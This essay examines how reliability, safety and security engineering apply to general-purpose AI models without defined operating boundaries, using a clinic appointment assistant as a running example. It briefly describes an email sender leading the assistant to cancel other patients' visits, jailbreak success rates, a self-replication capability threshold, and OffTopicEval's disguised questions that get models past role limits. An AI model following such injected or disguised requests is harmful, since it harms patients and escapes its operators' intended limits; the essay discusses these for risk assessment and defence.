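# Applying reliability and security engineering to general-purpose AI models without defined operating boundaries

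## What is an operating boundary, and why do engineers want one?

Reliability engineering is the discipline of assessing and improving how dependably a system does its job. The related field of safety engineering deals with the harm a system can do. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, date safety engineering to around 1950, when space flight and some military equipment brought risks that called for new methods. Methods for software followed in the 1980s. Security engineering deals with people who attack systems. Engineers in all three fields judge a system for stated uses under stated conditions, and they promise little or nothing about other uses or conditions.

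The limit of those uses and conditions is the system's operating boundary. A lift has a simple one, the maximum number of people and kilograms shown on a plate beside the buttons. AI products increasingly use general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data so that they can do many kinds of tasks. These models usually come without an operating boundary, but most established methods for judging safety and reliability assume that there is one. It is easiest to see how this assumption helps engineers in a field where they write the boundary down.

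### The operational design domain of a car

In automated driving, engineers call the written description of an operating boundary an operational design domain (ODD). It covers conditions such as road layout, speed limits, weather, geography and time of day.

A car's automated driving might be approved only for motorways in clear weather, because a car that drives itself safely there may not do so on city streets or in a storm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes this point with a similar example. The restriction also makes the engineers' work manageable. A motorway normally has no crossings, traffic lights or children playing at the kerb, so the team can spend its time on merging lorries, sudden tailbacks and debris in the lane.

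"Clear weather" is still too vague to test a car against. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes an ODD as having two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters, such as the car's speed, and the range allowed for each. The ontology records how the parameters constrain one another. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed, so ranges alone would permit the sharpest bend at top speed.

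Engineers can derive test scenarios from the ODD. In an example from Christensen and colleagues, "driving at night in the rain" becomes a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with precipitation and cloud cover above zero. That scenario lies outside the motorway car's ODD. An onboard monitor can compare current conditions with the ODD and detect that the car has left it. The car can then hand control back to the driver or pull over.

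An ODD approximates the real world, so a written boundary may have gaps even in the fields that invented the practice. Christensen and colleagues point out that experts can state some ranges easily but find it almost impossible to define in advance how certain parameters interact, especially where weather is involved. They propose computing the boundary from recorded operating data.

The idea applies well beyond cars. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and Khlaaf notes that no standard procedure exists for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every domain. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that needs very different safety assessments in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at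 risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near.

Some standards let engineers analyse a part before they know where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues found this hard in practice, even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors at the back only. An analyst who does not know the layout must work through all of them, which is more complicated than analysing one actual car.

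### What a reliability claim needs

Suppose a manufacturer announces that its car fails once in a million kilometres. The figure means little until the manufacturer explains what it counted as a failure. A crash clearly counts, but a moment when the driver had to grab the wheel might not. If those kilometres were all driven on dry motorways, the figure also doesn't help a buyer in a snowy city much, and if the manufacturer has since replaced the driving software, the figure may be of little use to anyone.

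Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if the failure is well defined, the boundary (which they call an operational envelope) is well specified and the evidence is well documented. The evidence holds only while the conditions stay materially the same. In an AI system, a new model, a reworded instruction or an extra software tool can require new tests of whatever it affects.

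Engineers also want a broad definition of failure. An AI system that produces the right result has still failed if it took an unauthorised action or exposed private data along the way. An average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures what a system can do, but not how likely it is to work correctly, without unacceptable side effects, each time someone uses it.

### Hazards, faults and failures

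In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump, which feeds a drug into a patient, running at the wrong rate. Risk combines the likelihood of a hazard leading to harm with the severity of that harm. A pump running at the wrong rate poses a small risk if the syringe holds salt water and a large one if it holds morphine, even if the pump fails equally often in both cases.

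Khlaaf defines the steps that lead up to a hazard using an international vocabulary standard for software and systems engineering. An error is a mistaken human action or an erroneous state of the system. A fault is the form that the error takes in the software. A failure occurs when the system can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. In the pump, a programmer might confuse two units of measurement (the error) and leave a wrong conversion factor in the code (the fault). The fault has no effect until months later, when a nurse enters a dose in the affected unit and the pump runs ten times too fast (the failure). This definition of failure assumes that somebody has specified the limits, so it too depends on an operating boundary.

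Failures are either random or systematic. A random failure happens in a physical part, as when a valve wears out or radiation upsets a circuit. Nobody can predict which valve will fail next, but a manufacturer with records of thousands of valves can state an average time between failures. A systematic failure comes from the design and recurs whenever its conditions recur. The pump's conversion factor is an example. A hospital can fix a worn valve by replacing it, but replacing the faulty pump with another of the same model brings back the same fault. If the hospital owns fifty such pumps, all fifty will fail on the same input. Only a change to the design or to something equally basic, such as the documentation, removes the cause. Software failures are systematic, even when they look erratic to the user.

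A system can also cause harm without failing. Khlaaf illustrates this with two requirements for an automated car. The system requirement, which states what the car is for, is that it must get into the correct lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement perfectly and still run a motorcyclist off the road. Khlaaf criticises much AI research for treating a system as safe once it does what its designers intended, which leaves out safety requirements.

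### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" to mean keeping a system from harming people, property or the natural environment, and "security" to mean keeping adversaries from harming the system or its data. Security engineers usually divide what they protect into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (they cannot stop the service).

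Safety and security overlap when an attack leads to an injury. Copying a car's location history breaches its security without physically hurting anyone, but disabling its brakes over a mobile connection also creates a hazard. Khlaaf therefore says a security threat can be a type of hazard. The methods still differ, because a safety analyst starts from the harm and looks for possible causes, while a security analyst starts from the system's weak points and the people who might exploit them.

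### Safety integrity levels

Engineers also need a way to state how dependable a protective device has to be. The most widely known scale comes from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electrical and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. A safety function keeps a hazard from causing harm, for example by closing a gas valve when the pressure gets too high. Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The bands below come from IEC (1997), a text written shortly before the standard's first edition.

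| Level | Probability of failure each time the function has to act (low demand) | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ |

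Each band includes its lower figure but not its upper one. PR electronics, an equipment vendor, prints the same bands on a reference poster for engineers.

The low-demand column covers functions that have to act no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as engineers test them, according to Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary. An emergency shut-off valve normally belongs there. A car's brakes belong in the other column because a driver uses them all the time. Khlaaf describes the levels by failure on demand alone, which covers only the low-demand column.

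IEC also limits the reliability that can be claimed for any single system to 1 failure in 100,000 demands, or one dangerous failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) of continuous running. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps both limits and describes them as the most that relatively complex systems can achieve at present. The second edition (2010) remains in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

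For software, the figures are mostly targets rather than measurements. According to the 1997 text, engineers can calculate whether they have met a target only for hardware, where random failures provide the data. The 2025 draft likewise states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. Developers can instead claim a target by meeting all the standard's requirements, which become stricter at higher levels. The label "SIL 3 software" therefore largely describes how carefully people built and checked the software. Whether that care achieves the stated failure rate is a matter of engineering judgement, backed by long experience with conventional software.

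The draft only partly extends that judgement to AI. It sorts AI software into three technology classes. It covers the first, and it covers the second if developers also follow a separate technical specification. For the third, it applies the levels only to the hardware that runs the software. IEC does not prescribe, for any technology, which level a given function needs, because that depends on detailed knowledge of the application.

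### A general-purpose model and a system built on it

A general-purpose model can help or harm people only as part of a system, which also includes its instructions, tools, data, permissions, users and surrounding software. Pan and colleagues describe how such a system can go wrong even when no part is obviously broken. For example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a repair procedure that the company has replaced, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

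Different people are usually responsible for the model and for the system that uses it. McDermid and colleagues call safety work on the general model "upstream" and safety work on a particular application "downstream". A developer working upstream might check whether a model will help someone make a bomb, while an engineer working downstream asks what could go wrong in a specific hospital or on a specific ship.

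To illustrate this division, suppose a clinic buys an appointment assistant from a small software company. The company built it on a general-purpose model rented from a large AI developer, whose other customers include law firms and game studios. The assistant reads patients' emails and can book, move and cancel visits in the clinic's calendar. When a patient writes that she cannot come on Thursday and asks for a time after four o'clock next week, the assistant finds her visit, searches the calendar, moves the visit and sends a reply. People in the field call such an assistant an agent because the model chooses these actions and carries them out through software tools. A receptionist can see what the assistant has done and reverse it.

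If 200 emails arrive each working day, the clinic receives about 50,000 a year. If the assistant mishandles one in a thousand, that is about fifty a year. The same failure rate would earn a respectable level for a shut-off valve used once a year, because the valve would fail on average only once in a thousand years.

The most serious hazard is that a patient who needs prompt care ends up without a visit. The risk depends on who the patient is, because a lost flu vaccination matters less than a lost check-up after surgery. Moving the wrong patient's visit because two patients share a surname is a failure. If a failure happens because the model tends to misread a certain date format, it is systematic and will keep affecting patients who write dates that way. But the assistant can also do harm while working as specified, for example by canceling a visit at the request of a man who writes that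 his chest hurts too much to travel.

The inbox creates a security risk because anyone who knows the address can write to it. A stranger might pose as a patient to learn when she will be at the clinic, which would breach confidentiality. The stranger might also send a message that leads the assistant to cancel other people's visits, which would be both a security failure and a safety hazard.

The clinic could write an operating boundary in a few lines: the assistant handles only routine visits for registered patients, gives no medical advice, and refers anything else to the receptionist. The company that sells the assistant could test it against that boundary. The developer of the underlying model has no such boundary to work from and may not know that the clinic exists.

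## Why is risk hard to assess when a model has no boundary?

The company that sells the clinic its assistant can assess one system for one job, but the developer of the underlying model would have to assess it for every job any customer might find for it. In March 2023, when companies were starting to sell access to models such as GPT-3 and Claude, Khlaaf argued that the number of applications made this task "intractable". Each application brings its own risks, and without an operating boundary nobody can know whether a list of applications is complete.

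Khlaaf proposes that developers and auditors write a boundary for each intended use of a general model and assess the risks inside it. She compares the problem with type certification, the aviation practice of approving one aircraft design at a time. Manufacturers don't have to wait for a way to certify every conceivable vehicle, and she thinks it would be just as unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task.

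Her argument rests on how safety engineers work rather than on an experiment, and it combines several difficulties that are easier to judge separately. An assessor needs a list of hazards, a likelihood and a severity for each one, and evidence that is still valid. The lack of a boundary makes all four harder to obtain.

### Hazards that nobody can list

Suppose the clinic had bought a simpler program that only sorts emails into "urgent" and "routine". It could make two kinds of mistake, and an analyst could trace the consequences of each. An urgent email marked as routine might wait until the next morning, while a routine one marked as urgent would waste a few minutes of a nurse's time.

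A model that generates text can be wrong in far more ways than a sorting program. Patro, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems*, describe the difference by counting how many values in an output can vary independently for a given input. That number is small and fixed for a sorting program, but they can give no fixed number for a model that generates text, because it may answer the same question with any of countless texts that differ in meaning.

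The analyst also has to know how people will use the output, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that developers may not foresee every application. Existing catalogues of AI harms could serve as a starting point, though Khlaaf objects that a catalogue does not show how a harm would arise in a particular system or how probable it is. For example, an entry such as "false information" would not help an analyst anticipate the case of the man with chest pain whose visit the clinic's assistant cancels, because the assistant has told him nothing false. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) repeats an earlier warning that a catalogue can look complete when it isn't.

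### One model with two failure rates

Even with a full list of hazards, an assessor would need to know how often people ask for each kind of task. Reliability engineers call this information the operational profile, which lists the demands a system receives in use and the share of each.

In an invented example, a model does three types of office task. It fails at 0.1% of simple look-ups, 1% of summaries and 10% of attempts to reconcile two sets of accounts. Its overall failure rate is the average of these rates, weighted by each task's share of the work.

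| Task | Failure rate | Share in office A | Adds to A's rate | Share in office B | Adds to B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Summarising a report | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Reconciling accounts | 10% | 1% | 0.10% | 20% | 2.00% |
| All tasks | | 100% | 0.28% | 100% | 2.35% |

In 100,000 tasks with the same model, office A would see about 280 failures and office B about 2,350. If the two offices send the developer equal amounts of work, the developer will measure an average failure rate of about 1.3%, which is too high for office A and too low for office B.

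The failure rate can also change within one office. People who find that the model handles look-ups well may start giving it the accounts, and failures will then become more common even though the model has not changed.

Unfamiliar tasks make the estimate much less certain. Suppose 2% of office A's work is a new task that nobody has tested, while the other 98% keeps its old mix. If the model never fails at the new task, the overall failure rate is about 0.27%. If it always fails, the rate is about 2.27%. The developer can't narrow that range without finding out what the new task is and testing the model on it.

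Developers could learn more about their models' operational profiles from usage records. Ziosi and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised usage statistics, but describe disclosure overall as limited. Developers may also know very little about how people use models they download and run on their own machines.

Risk assessment assumes that somebody can recognise a failure. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, contrasts older AI tools, whose accuracy analysts could calculate against a predefined task, with general-purpose ones, whose open-ended outputs have no settled standard of correctness. A number-plate reader gets a plate right or wrong, but if a model summarises a witness statement and leaves out the colour of a jacket, detectives may disagree about whether the omission is a failure or good editing.

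Khlaaf's method needs a likelihood for each hazard, but she leaves estimating it to future research. She explains that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. An assessor with a written boundary for the office would therefore know which failure rates to measure, but someone would still have to measure them.

### The same mistake in different places

In Khlaaf's method, an assessor also gives each hazard one of four severity categories, from minor to catastrophic. Suppose a model sometimes drops the word "not" when it translates. In a hotel review, this error might lead someone to book a disappointing hotel, but in a leaflet that tells patients not to take two medicines together, it could kill someone. An assessor who sees only the model has no good basis for choosing a category.

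According to McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions (known as jailbreaks) have succeeded tens of percent of the time in developers' tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the success rate of attacks on safeguards as falling but still relatively high. McDermid and colleagues decline to conclude from such figures alone that the risk is unacceptable, because that depends on the context of use; jailbreaking a tool that suggests names for pets, for example, may produce nothing worse than rude names.

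Assessing one application at a time can underestimate severity, though. If a railway's booking system fails, travellers can take a coach or a plane. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed in the same way at the same time. An assessor who looks only at the railway would probably miss such a joint failure, so Khlaaf's approach also needs somebody to look across applications.

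### Evidence that expires

Safety engineers have historically focused on the decision to put a system into service, and McDermid and colleagues say that later updates received less scrutiny. General-purpose models change much faster, and users can adapt them after release.

Pan and colleagues found that a change to any part of an AI system can require new tests, but the person who makes the change often doesn't hold the evidence. Suppose the clinic's software supplier gives the assistant a tool that reads laboratory results, so that it can offer earlier visits to patients who need them. The model's developer never tested a system with that tool and may not know it was added. Later, the developer replaces the model with a newer version. The supplier tested its system only with the old model, so it may need to test again even though it has changed nothing since.

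Evidence about a model can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. A finding that a model can't do something dangerous may stop being valid when somebody builds better software around the model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluation reports record the system version, the environment, the task, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the test to a real risk. Later readers can then see whether the evidence still applies or the tests need to be run again.

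### Upstream and downstream assessment

Because of these difficulties, McDermid and colleagues separate upstream work on a model from downstream work on an application. Upstream developers run benchmarks, hire experts to search for flaws (red teaming) and conduct controlled field tests. Downstream engineers start with a hazard in a known setting and trace its possible causes.

Upstream findings can help downstream engineers ask better questions. Researchers know, for example, that a model may perform worse when conditions differ from those in its training data, a problem called distributional shift. But a carmaker can't tell from this whether a car that learned to drive in France will be safe in Germany. According to McDermid and colleagues, the carmaker would have to find out whether the road signs differ, whether the same sign has the same meaning, and whether signs are the same size, which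 affects how far away the car can detect them.

McDermid and colleagues note that people also use general models directly, for many different tasks, without a downstream engineer building a specific application. Khlaaf's advice to assess each intended use is hard to follow when users decide on the use as they type. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators could concentrate on direct uses, such as attempts to influence elections, while existing authorities cover applications in their own fields, such as a maritime authority dealing with AI that plans ships' voyages.

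Car manufacturers have a procedure that falls between upstream and downstream assessment. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, a supplier can develop a part as a "safety element out of context" before knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the context and assesses the part against them. The carmaker must later check that the assumptions hold in the car. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes checking whether the supplier has considered how the part will fit into the larger system and whether the manufacturer has considered how people will use that system.

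McDermid and colleagues know the difficulties first-hand, because one of them advised on the electric motor described in the previous section. The motor does the same simple job in every possible layout, but the same fault can have different effects in each, which complicates the analysis. If a motor that drives a single wheel suddenly stops, the car may pull to one side. If the motor drives the whole rear axle, the car is more likely just to lose power.

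A general model does many jobs in many settings. Its developer could assume, for example, that a person will check each output before anyone acts on it. That may be true in a law firm but not in a video game that generates dialogue as people play. The developer would need a set of assumptions for each kind of customer, and would depend on every customer to check that they hold. This method could work for a few well-understood uses, but the list of possible uses would still have no end.

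### Judging a model by its capabilities

Developers reply that they can recognise some dangers without knowing what a model will be used for. Most of them use capability thresholds, an approach explained in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model may pose an unacceptable risk unless its developer adds protections. The Forum's example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

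This is a good reply to Khlaaf for dangers of that kind. The developer does not need to know whether its customers are clinics or game studios, because anyone with access to the model might ask for the instructions, and the harm could be enormous wherever they ask from. A reassuring test result is also useful, because if the model really cannot help with a pathogen, an application can't get that help from it, though it might get it elsewhere. The developer can also run the test before release, while it can still withhold the model.

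Developers have acted on such tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a threshold. They strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. Similarly, the EU's AI Act ties "systemic risk" to a model's high-impact capabilities, as *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) explains.

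The Forum agrees that a limit on risk itself would be the more direct measure. Aviation regulators can set one because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. AI developers lack comparable data, and the Forum adds that their models may fail in unprecedented ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk. Most set capability levels instead, though one developer, Cohere, rates the likelihood and severity of harm in context.

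Capability thresholds work best when the ability itself is dangerous, which isn't true of most of the clinic's hazards. An assistant that cancels the visit of a man with chest pain uses only harmless abilities, such as reading an email and changing a calendar. The harm comes from its poor judgement. A model could therefore hurt patients without crossing any capability threshold, and a more capable model that does cross one might serve the clinic better. The Forum itself says that capability thresholds alone may miss important facts about how people use a system after release. Ziosi and colleagues add that these thresholds suit some harms poorly, including violations of fundamental rights, because performance tests may not reveal them.

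Even the dangers that developers track depend on context. McDermid and colleagues discuss Google DeepMind's threshold for autonomy, which concerns models that can acquire resources and run additional copies of themselves. They compare the capabilities on Google DeepMind's list to what aviation engineers call particular risks, such as an engine that breaks apart and cuts the aircraft's power, hydraulic and fuel lines. Such events deserve special study because their effects can spread so far. But a model that copies itself might only produce more pictures of cats, or it might search for signs of cancer, so they think nobody can judge the benefit or the risk without knowing the application.

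Cyberattacks show how much a risk estimate depends on information from outside the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that the same capability can pose a manageable risk in one context and an intolerable one in another, depending on the protections available and the current threats. Ziosi and colleagues describe criminal groups that use AI to collect email addresses and to write malicious software and convincing messages to small and medium-sized companies. This could make attacks more frequent and more successful. To estimate the added damage, an analyst would need to know roughly how many such groups exist, how often they attack and how well the companies defend themselves, which can't be learned by testing the model.

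Researchers have nevertheless begun to make such estimates. Ziosi and colleagues report that one team has applied a method for quantifying risk to nine models of cyber risk. The team breaks a scenario into steps, estimates what would happen without AI, and uses test results to judge how much AI changes each step. "Intractable" is therefore too strong a word for a few carefully chosen scenarios, though it still seems right for everything people might do with a general model.

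A developer could then set a risk threshold like those proposed in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, such as a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Whether a model meets such a threshold depends on what it is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers differ in whether they compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If a rule let each model raise the likelihood of some harm by a tenth over its predecessor, ten successive models that each raised it by the full tenth would all pass, but together they would make the harm about 2.6 times as likely.

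Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that international governance efforts have not yet produced an agreed level for AI. They want the public to help set that level through democratic deliberation.

### Standards written for narrow AI

A company that follows Khlaaf's advice and assesses a single application may find only partial guidance in existing standards. The main international standards for managing AI risk are ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, both from 2023. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature and concluded that these standards primarily address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task. They identified several places where the standards do not fit a general model.

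A risk assessment normally begins with a statement of intended use. Assessors should also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for anticipating it immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on the instructions and tools that other people supply. They found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone might misuse their systems.

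Sorting systems into categories can save an assessor some of this work. British policy groups AI by the sector in which people use it, while the EU's AI Act groups it by level of risk. A general model may belong in several categories, and a company that picks the wrong one may assess the wrong things. Some companies may also pick a category because it carries lighter duties.

Under the standards, an organisation should also work out its role, such as producer, provider or customer of an AI system. With general models, these roles overlap. If the clinic's software supplier trains the rented model further on its own appointment records, it is both the developer's customer and partly a producer. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list everything such a system depends on, or to record who is responsible where one company's product connects to another's.

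In the clinic, the developer may assume that the supplier tests how the model reads dates, while the supplier assumes that the developer has already done so. Even if each company assesses its own part carefully, the assistant could still book 4 March for a patient who wrote "3/4" to mean 3 April.

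## Can a boundary be drawn around a general model?

The clinic could write its boundary in a few lines because it had one job in mind. The software supplier also has to keep the assistant within that boundary, and something has to detect requests that fall outside it. All three tasks are harder with a general-purpose model than with a motorway car.

### Writing the boundary down

Roads and weather, the main subjects of a car's ODD, mean nothing to an email assistant. Khlaaf therefore proposes five categories that suit AI systems of any kind. An assessor fills them in for one intended use and has to consider all five, even those that don't look risky. The clinic's supplier might do it like this:

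| Category | What it covers | The clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field and the job | Health care; booking, moving and cancelling routine visits for registered patients, without medical advice |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, runs or oversees the system, or whose data it handles | Patients, relatives who write for them, the receptionist, doctors, the supplier, the model's developer |
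| Vector | The routes by which data enters the system and its outputs take effect | Incoming emails, the rented model, the calendar tool, outgoing replies |
| Protected characteristics | Traits that could expose people to unequal harm | Age, disability, language, pregnancy, state of health |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Patient records, the calendar, staff time, money |

The exercise raises questions that the short version of the boundary left out. Khlaaf wants assessors to state what each human overseer should do, because a vague "human in the loop" can hide a risk. The clinic's receptionist can reverse a wrong cancellation, but that helps only if she looks at the calendar before someone else takes the slot. When considering the protected characteristics category, the supplier might realise that it tested the assistant only on emails in fluent English. Khlaaf also encourages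 organisations to add their own categories. The clinic might add opening hours, since nobody reads referred emails at night.

Her categories cover what an assessor should consider but don't specify where each limit lies. Engineers of physical systems can be more exact. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive a boundary for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind another object, and trace the events that could cause it. They then give each relevant condition a unit and a range. They measure light in lux and fog by visibility, with the worst class of fog starting below 60 metres. The car can check these values as it drives.

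The limit "gives no medical advice" has no unit of measurement. If the assistant reminds a patient not to eat before a blood test, doctors might disagree about whether that is advice or part of the booking. The supplier can settle such cases with examples, but patients will keep writing emails that no example covers.

A large boundary may be easier to handle in smaller pieces. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a car in which a simple, conventionally engineered backup can override the AI. A single backup for all conditions may step in too often or too crudely, for example by braking hard at a false alarm. They propose several backups, each for a small set of conditions, or "micro-ODD". In traffic, forward-looking radar could trigger the emergency brakes. On a highway, cameras could look further ahead and the car could simply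 slow down. A detector would identify the car's current micro-ODD and select the matching backup.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose this design for driving, where they think the detector's task is simple enough that it might not need AI. Sorting emails by meaning is much harder and would probably need another language model. But the clinic's supplier could sort the assistant's actions instead. Ordinary software can recognise a cancellation, because the calendar receives it in a fixed format, and can look up whether the visit follows an operation. The assistant might then move routine check-ups by itself, while every cancellation of a post-surgery visit waits for the receptionist. The section on security covers limits enforced by permissions.

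### Taking the boundary from records of use

If experts can't write a boundary, they might be able to compute one from records. In the method that Christensen and colleagues propose, each recorded condition produces a score around itself that fades with distance. To judge a new condition, the method combines the scores from all the records:

score = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

Here a₁ is the first record's contribution, a₂ the second's, and so on. Two nearby records that each contribute 0.6 give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition counts as inside the boundary if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold using held-out normal records, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of them.

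Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes and on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They knew the true boundary in both cases, so they could check the result. More than 99% of the test conditions the method placed inside the boundary belonged there, while accepting every condition would have been right only 79% and 74% of the time. At the threshold they had calibrated, however, the method identified only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical boundary and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The records did not cover large parts of the permitted range.

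Christensen and colleagues also warn that such a boundary shows where operating data are dense, which is different from where operation is safe. Suppose the clinic's supplier computed a boundary from a year of emails. Questions about what test results mean would fall inside because many patients ask them, although the clinic wants a doctor to answer them. Requests for a sign-language interpreter might be rare enough to fall outside, although the assistant should handle them.

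The method also needs conditions that engineers can express as numbers, such as an aircraft's altitude. A supplier could use a second AI model to turn emails into numbers, but would then have to show that this model works on every kind of email. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their work for a similar reason, since such a detector would need its own training, safety argument and even its own ODD.

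These limits matter for general chatbots because developers hold large records of what users ask. If a developer's usage statistics showed that one conversation in ten concerns health, the developer would have good reason to test health questions thoroughly and could include the figure in an operational profile. The figure wouldn't show which of those questions the model answers safely. The most dangerous use, such as a parent asking how much medicine to give a premature baby, might also be too rare to appear in a published table. Usage data can therefore help developers decide what to test, but someone still has to decide which uses to support.

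### Intended purpose in European law

Manufacturers have long had to make that decision under European product law. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, explain that a product's intended purpose determines which safety requirements it must meet. For example, geotextiles (permeable fabrics used to reinforce or drain the ground) must meet different standards when sold for roads than when sold for dams. The purpose can also decide whether a sale is valid. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised, because the buyer wanted it for competitions and it was too tall to enter.

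The EU's AI Act adopted this idea. In the drafts that Boine and Rolnick discuss, the latest from June 2023, the intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions. The provider states it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The purpose helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk. If it does, the purpose also affects how the provider must test the system, how accurate it must be and how long the provider must keep its logs. Under the drafts, testing need not go beyond what the purpose requires.

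The clinic's supplier could work with these rules, since it already describes the assistant's purpose in its sales brochure. The model's developer has no comparably specific purpose to state. Boine and Rolnick point out that GPT-3, which had no intended purpose in this sense, appeared in June 2020, ten months before the first draft of the Act. They also mention researchers who used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Someone else might use the same model to answer emails, and a law based on purpose would treat these two uses very differently.

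A developer could declare a purpose so broad that it excludes nothing, or one so narrow that most customers ignore it. Boine and Rolnick compare the late addition of rules for general systems to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The Act's rules on systemic risk are based on a model's capabilities rather than its declared purpose.

Documenting an intended purpose also does not change what the software does. If a patient asks the appointment assistant about chest pain and gets an answer, a court can use the stated purpose to determine who was responsible, but the supplier needs some other way to prevent that answer.

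### Keeping a model in its role

The easiest way to draw a boundary around a general model is to tell it its role. A company that builds on such a model usually does this in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well these instructions work. They wrote system prompts for 21 roles, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler much like the clinic's assistant. Each prompt listed what the assistant should do and what it must refuse, gave examples, and included rules for resisting manipulation.

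The researchers then asked each assistant 50 questions that belonged to its role and 3,351 that did not, mostly factual questions from a standard multiple-choice test. They also had a language model disguise each off-topic question as one that belonged. For example, it might reword a geometry problem for the medical scheduler as a question about the floor area of a waiting room. They tested 20 models with openly available weights in English, Chinese and Hindi, and six closed models in English. The table gives some of the English results.

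| Model | Accepted questions within its role | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

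Lei and colleagues combine the three figures into one score, which can hide important differences. Mistral scores 80 and Qwen-3 scores 78. If the same rates applied at the clinic, an assistant built on Mistral would turn away about 54 of 200 proper emails a day. One built on Qwen-3 would turn away about two, but would answer most of the disguised questions.

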